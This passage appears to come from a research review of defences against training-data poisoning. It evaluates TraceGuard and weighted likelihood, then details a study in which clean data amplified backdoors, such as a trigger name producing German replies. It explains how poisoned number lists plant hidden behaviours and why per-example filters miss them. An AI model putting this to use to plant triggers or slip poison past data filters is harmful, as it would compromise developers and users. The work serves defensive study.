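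TraceGuard can also remove too much clean data. When 25% of the TokenSwap data was poisoned, it found all the poison but removed half the data set, including a third of the clean examples. In tests that varied the share of data poisoned by BadCLIP++, it missed every poisoned pair at all four rates below 5% while removing a tenth of the data. Yet it found every poisoned pair in the main BadCLIP++ test, where the poisoned share was about 0.3%, judging by its published removal rates.

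On unpoisoned data, TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the examples in single-source collections and 20% of those in a mixed one, where it removed 6% of the examples from one source and 41% from another. TraceGuard therefore adapts its budget but doesn't reduce it to zero on clean data. Weighted likelihood is efficient because its discounting does fall to zero on such data.

Removing most of the poison doesn't always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned pairs in one attack, but the success rate stayed at about 94%. In a separate control run, removing only the pairs TraceGuard had detected left the rate at 79%, while removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%.

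### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data doesn't always make up for removing too little poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data made the poison stronger. In their main experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only responses that were lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered Michael in German.

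After training on the poisoned lists plus 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Extra training doesn't explain the difference, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

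The effect also appeared with other behaviours. The table shows how often each one occurred when the trigger was present.

| Planted behaviour | Poison alone | With similar clean data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Classifying other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The last row comes from a small image classifier. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7. The test used patched digits of other classes. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 strengthened the backdoor. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 reduced the rate to 6.2%, so clean data strengthened the backdoor only when it resembled the poisoned images.

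Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression on two features, the task and the trigger. In the poisoned lists the two always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with the behaviour. The task is the larger feature, so a penalty on large coefficients favours attributing the behaviour to it, and the behaviour then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean lists contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves only the trigger to explain it. With nₚ poisoned and n꜀ clean examples, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

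L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where q measures how closely the clean data resemble the poison, from 0 to 1, and a and c describe the penalties on the task and the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data. It rises to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, but stays at 0.03 if the clean data are unrelated (q = 0).

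This undermines any weight based on each example alone. Neither the poisoned lists nor the clean lists produced any German on their own, but the mixture produced a great deal, so the effects of the two sets don't simply add up. The same poisoned example is therefore almost harmless in one data set and harmful in another, yet a weight based on that example alone has to be the same in both. A score like GradSentry's might still flag the example as unusual, but it can't measure how much damage the example will do.

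Partial discounting doesn't help much in the regression model either. Halving the weight of every poisoned example amounts to halving nₚ, which lowers L only from 0.76 to 0.62. Weighted likelihood uses the rest of the data when it sets an example's weight, but only to check whether the data agree with the model at that point. The clean lists don't lower the poisoned lists' weights, because they answer different prompts and so don't contradict them.

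The digit classifier is an easier case because Clarke and colleagues had first trained it on correct labels. A patched 3 labelled 7 would probably have fitted badly at the start, so computing each example's weight then and keeping it fixed might have stopped the attack.

Clarke and colleagues tested small models, using poison they built themselves. The effect also has limits. With 100,000 clean lists, the main model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour, and one model learned it from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. But the results show that a defender can train a model on a suspicious batch, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor by adding the batch to the main data set.

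As a possible defence that requires no weights, Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising whatever identifies a source, such as its templates or tags, before mixing data from several sources. When they removed the users' names from all the prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had been above 90%. They haven't yet tested the suggestion as a defence, and it works only if the defender removes the feature that the attacker chose.
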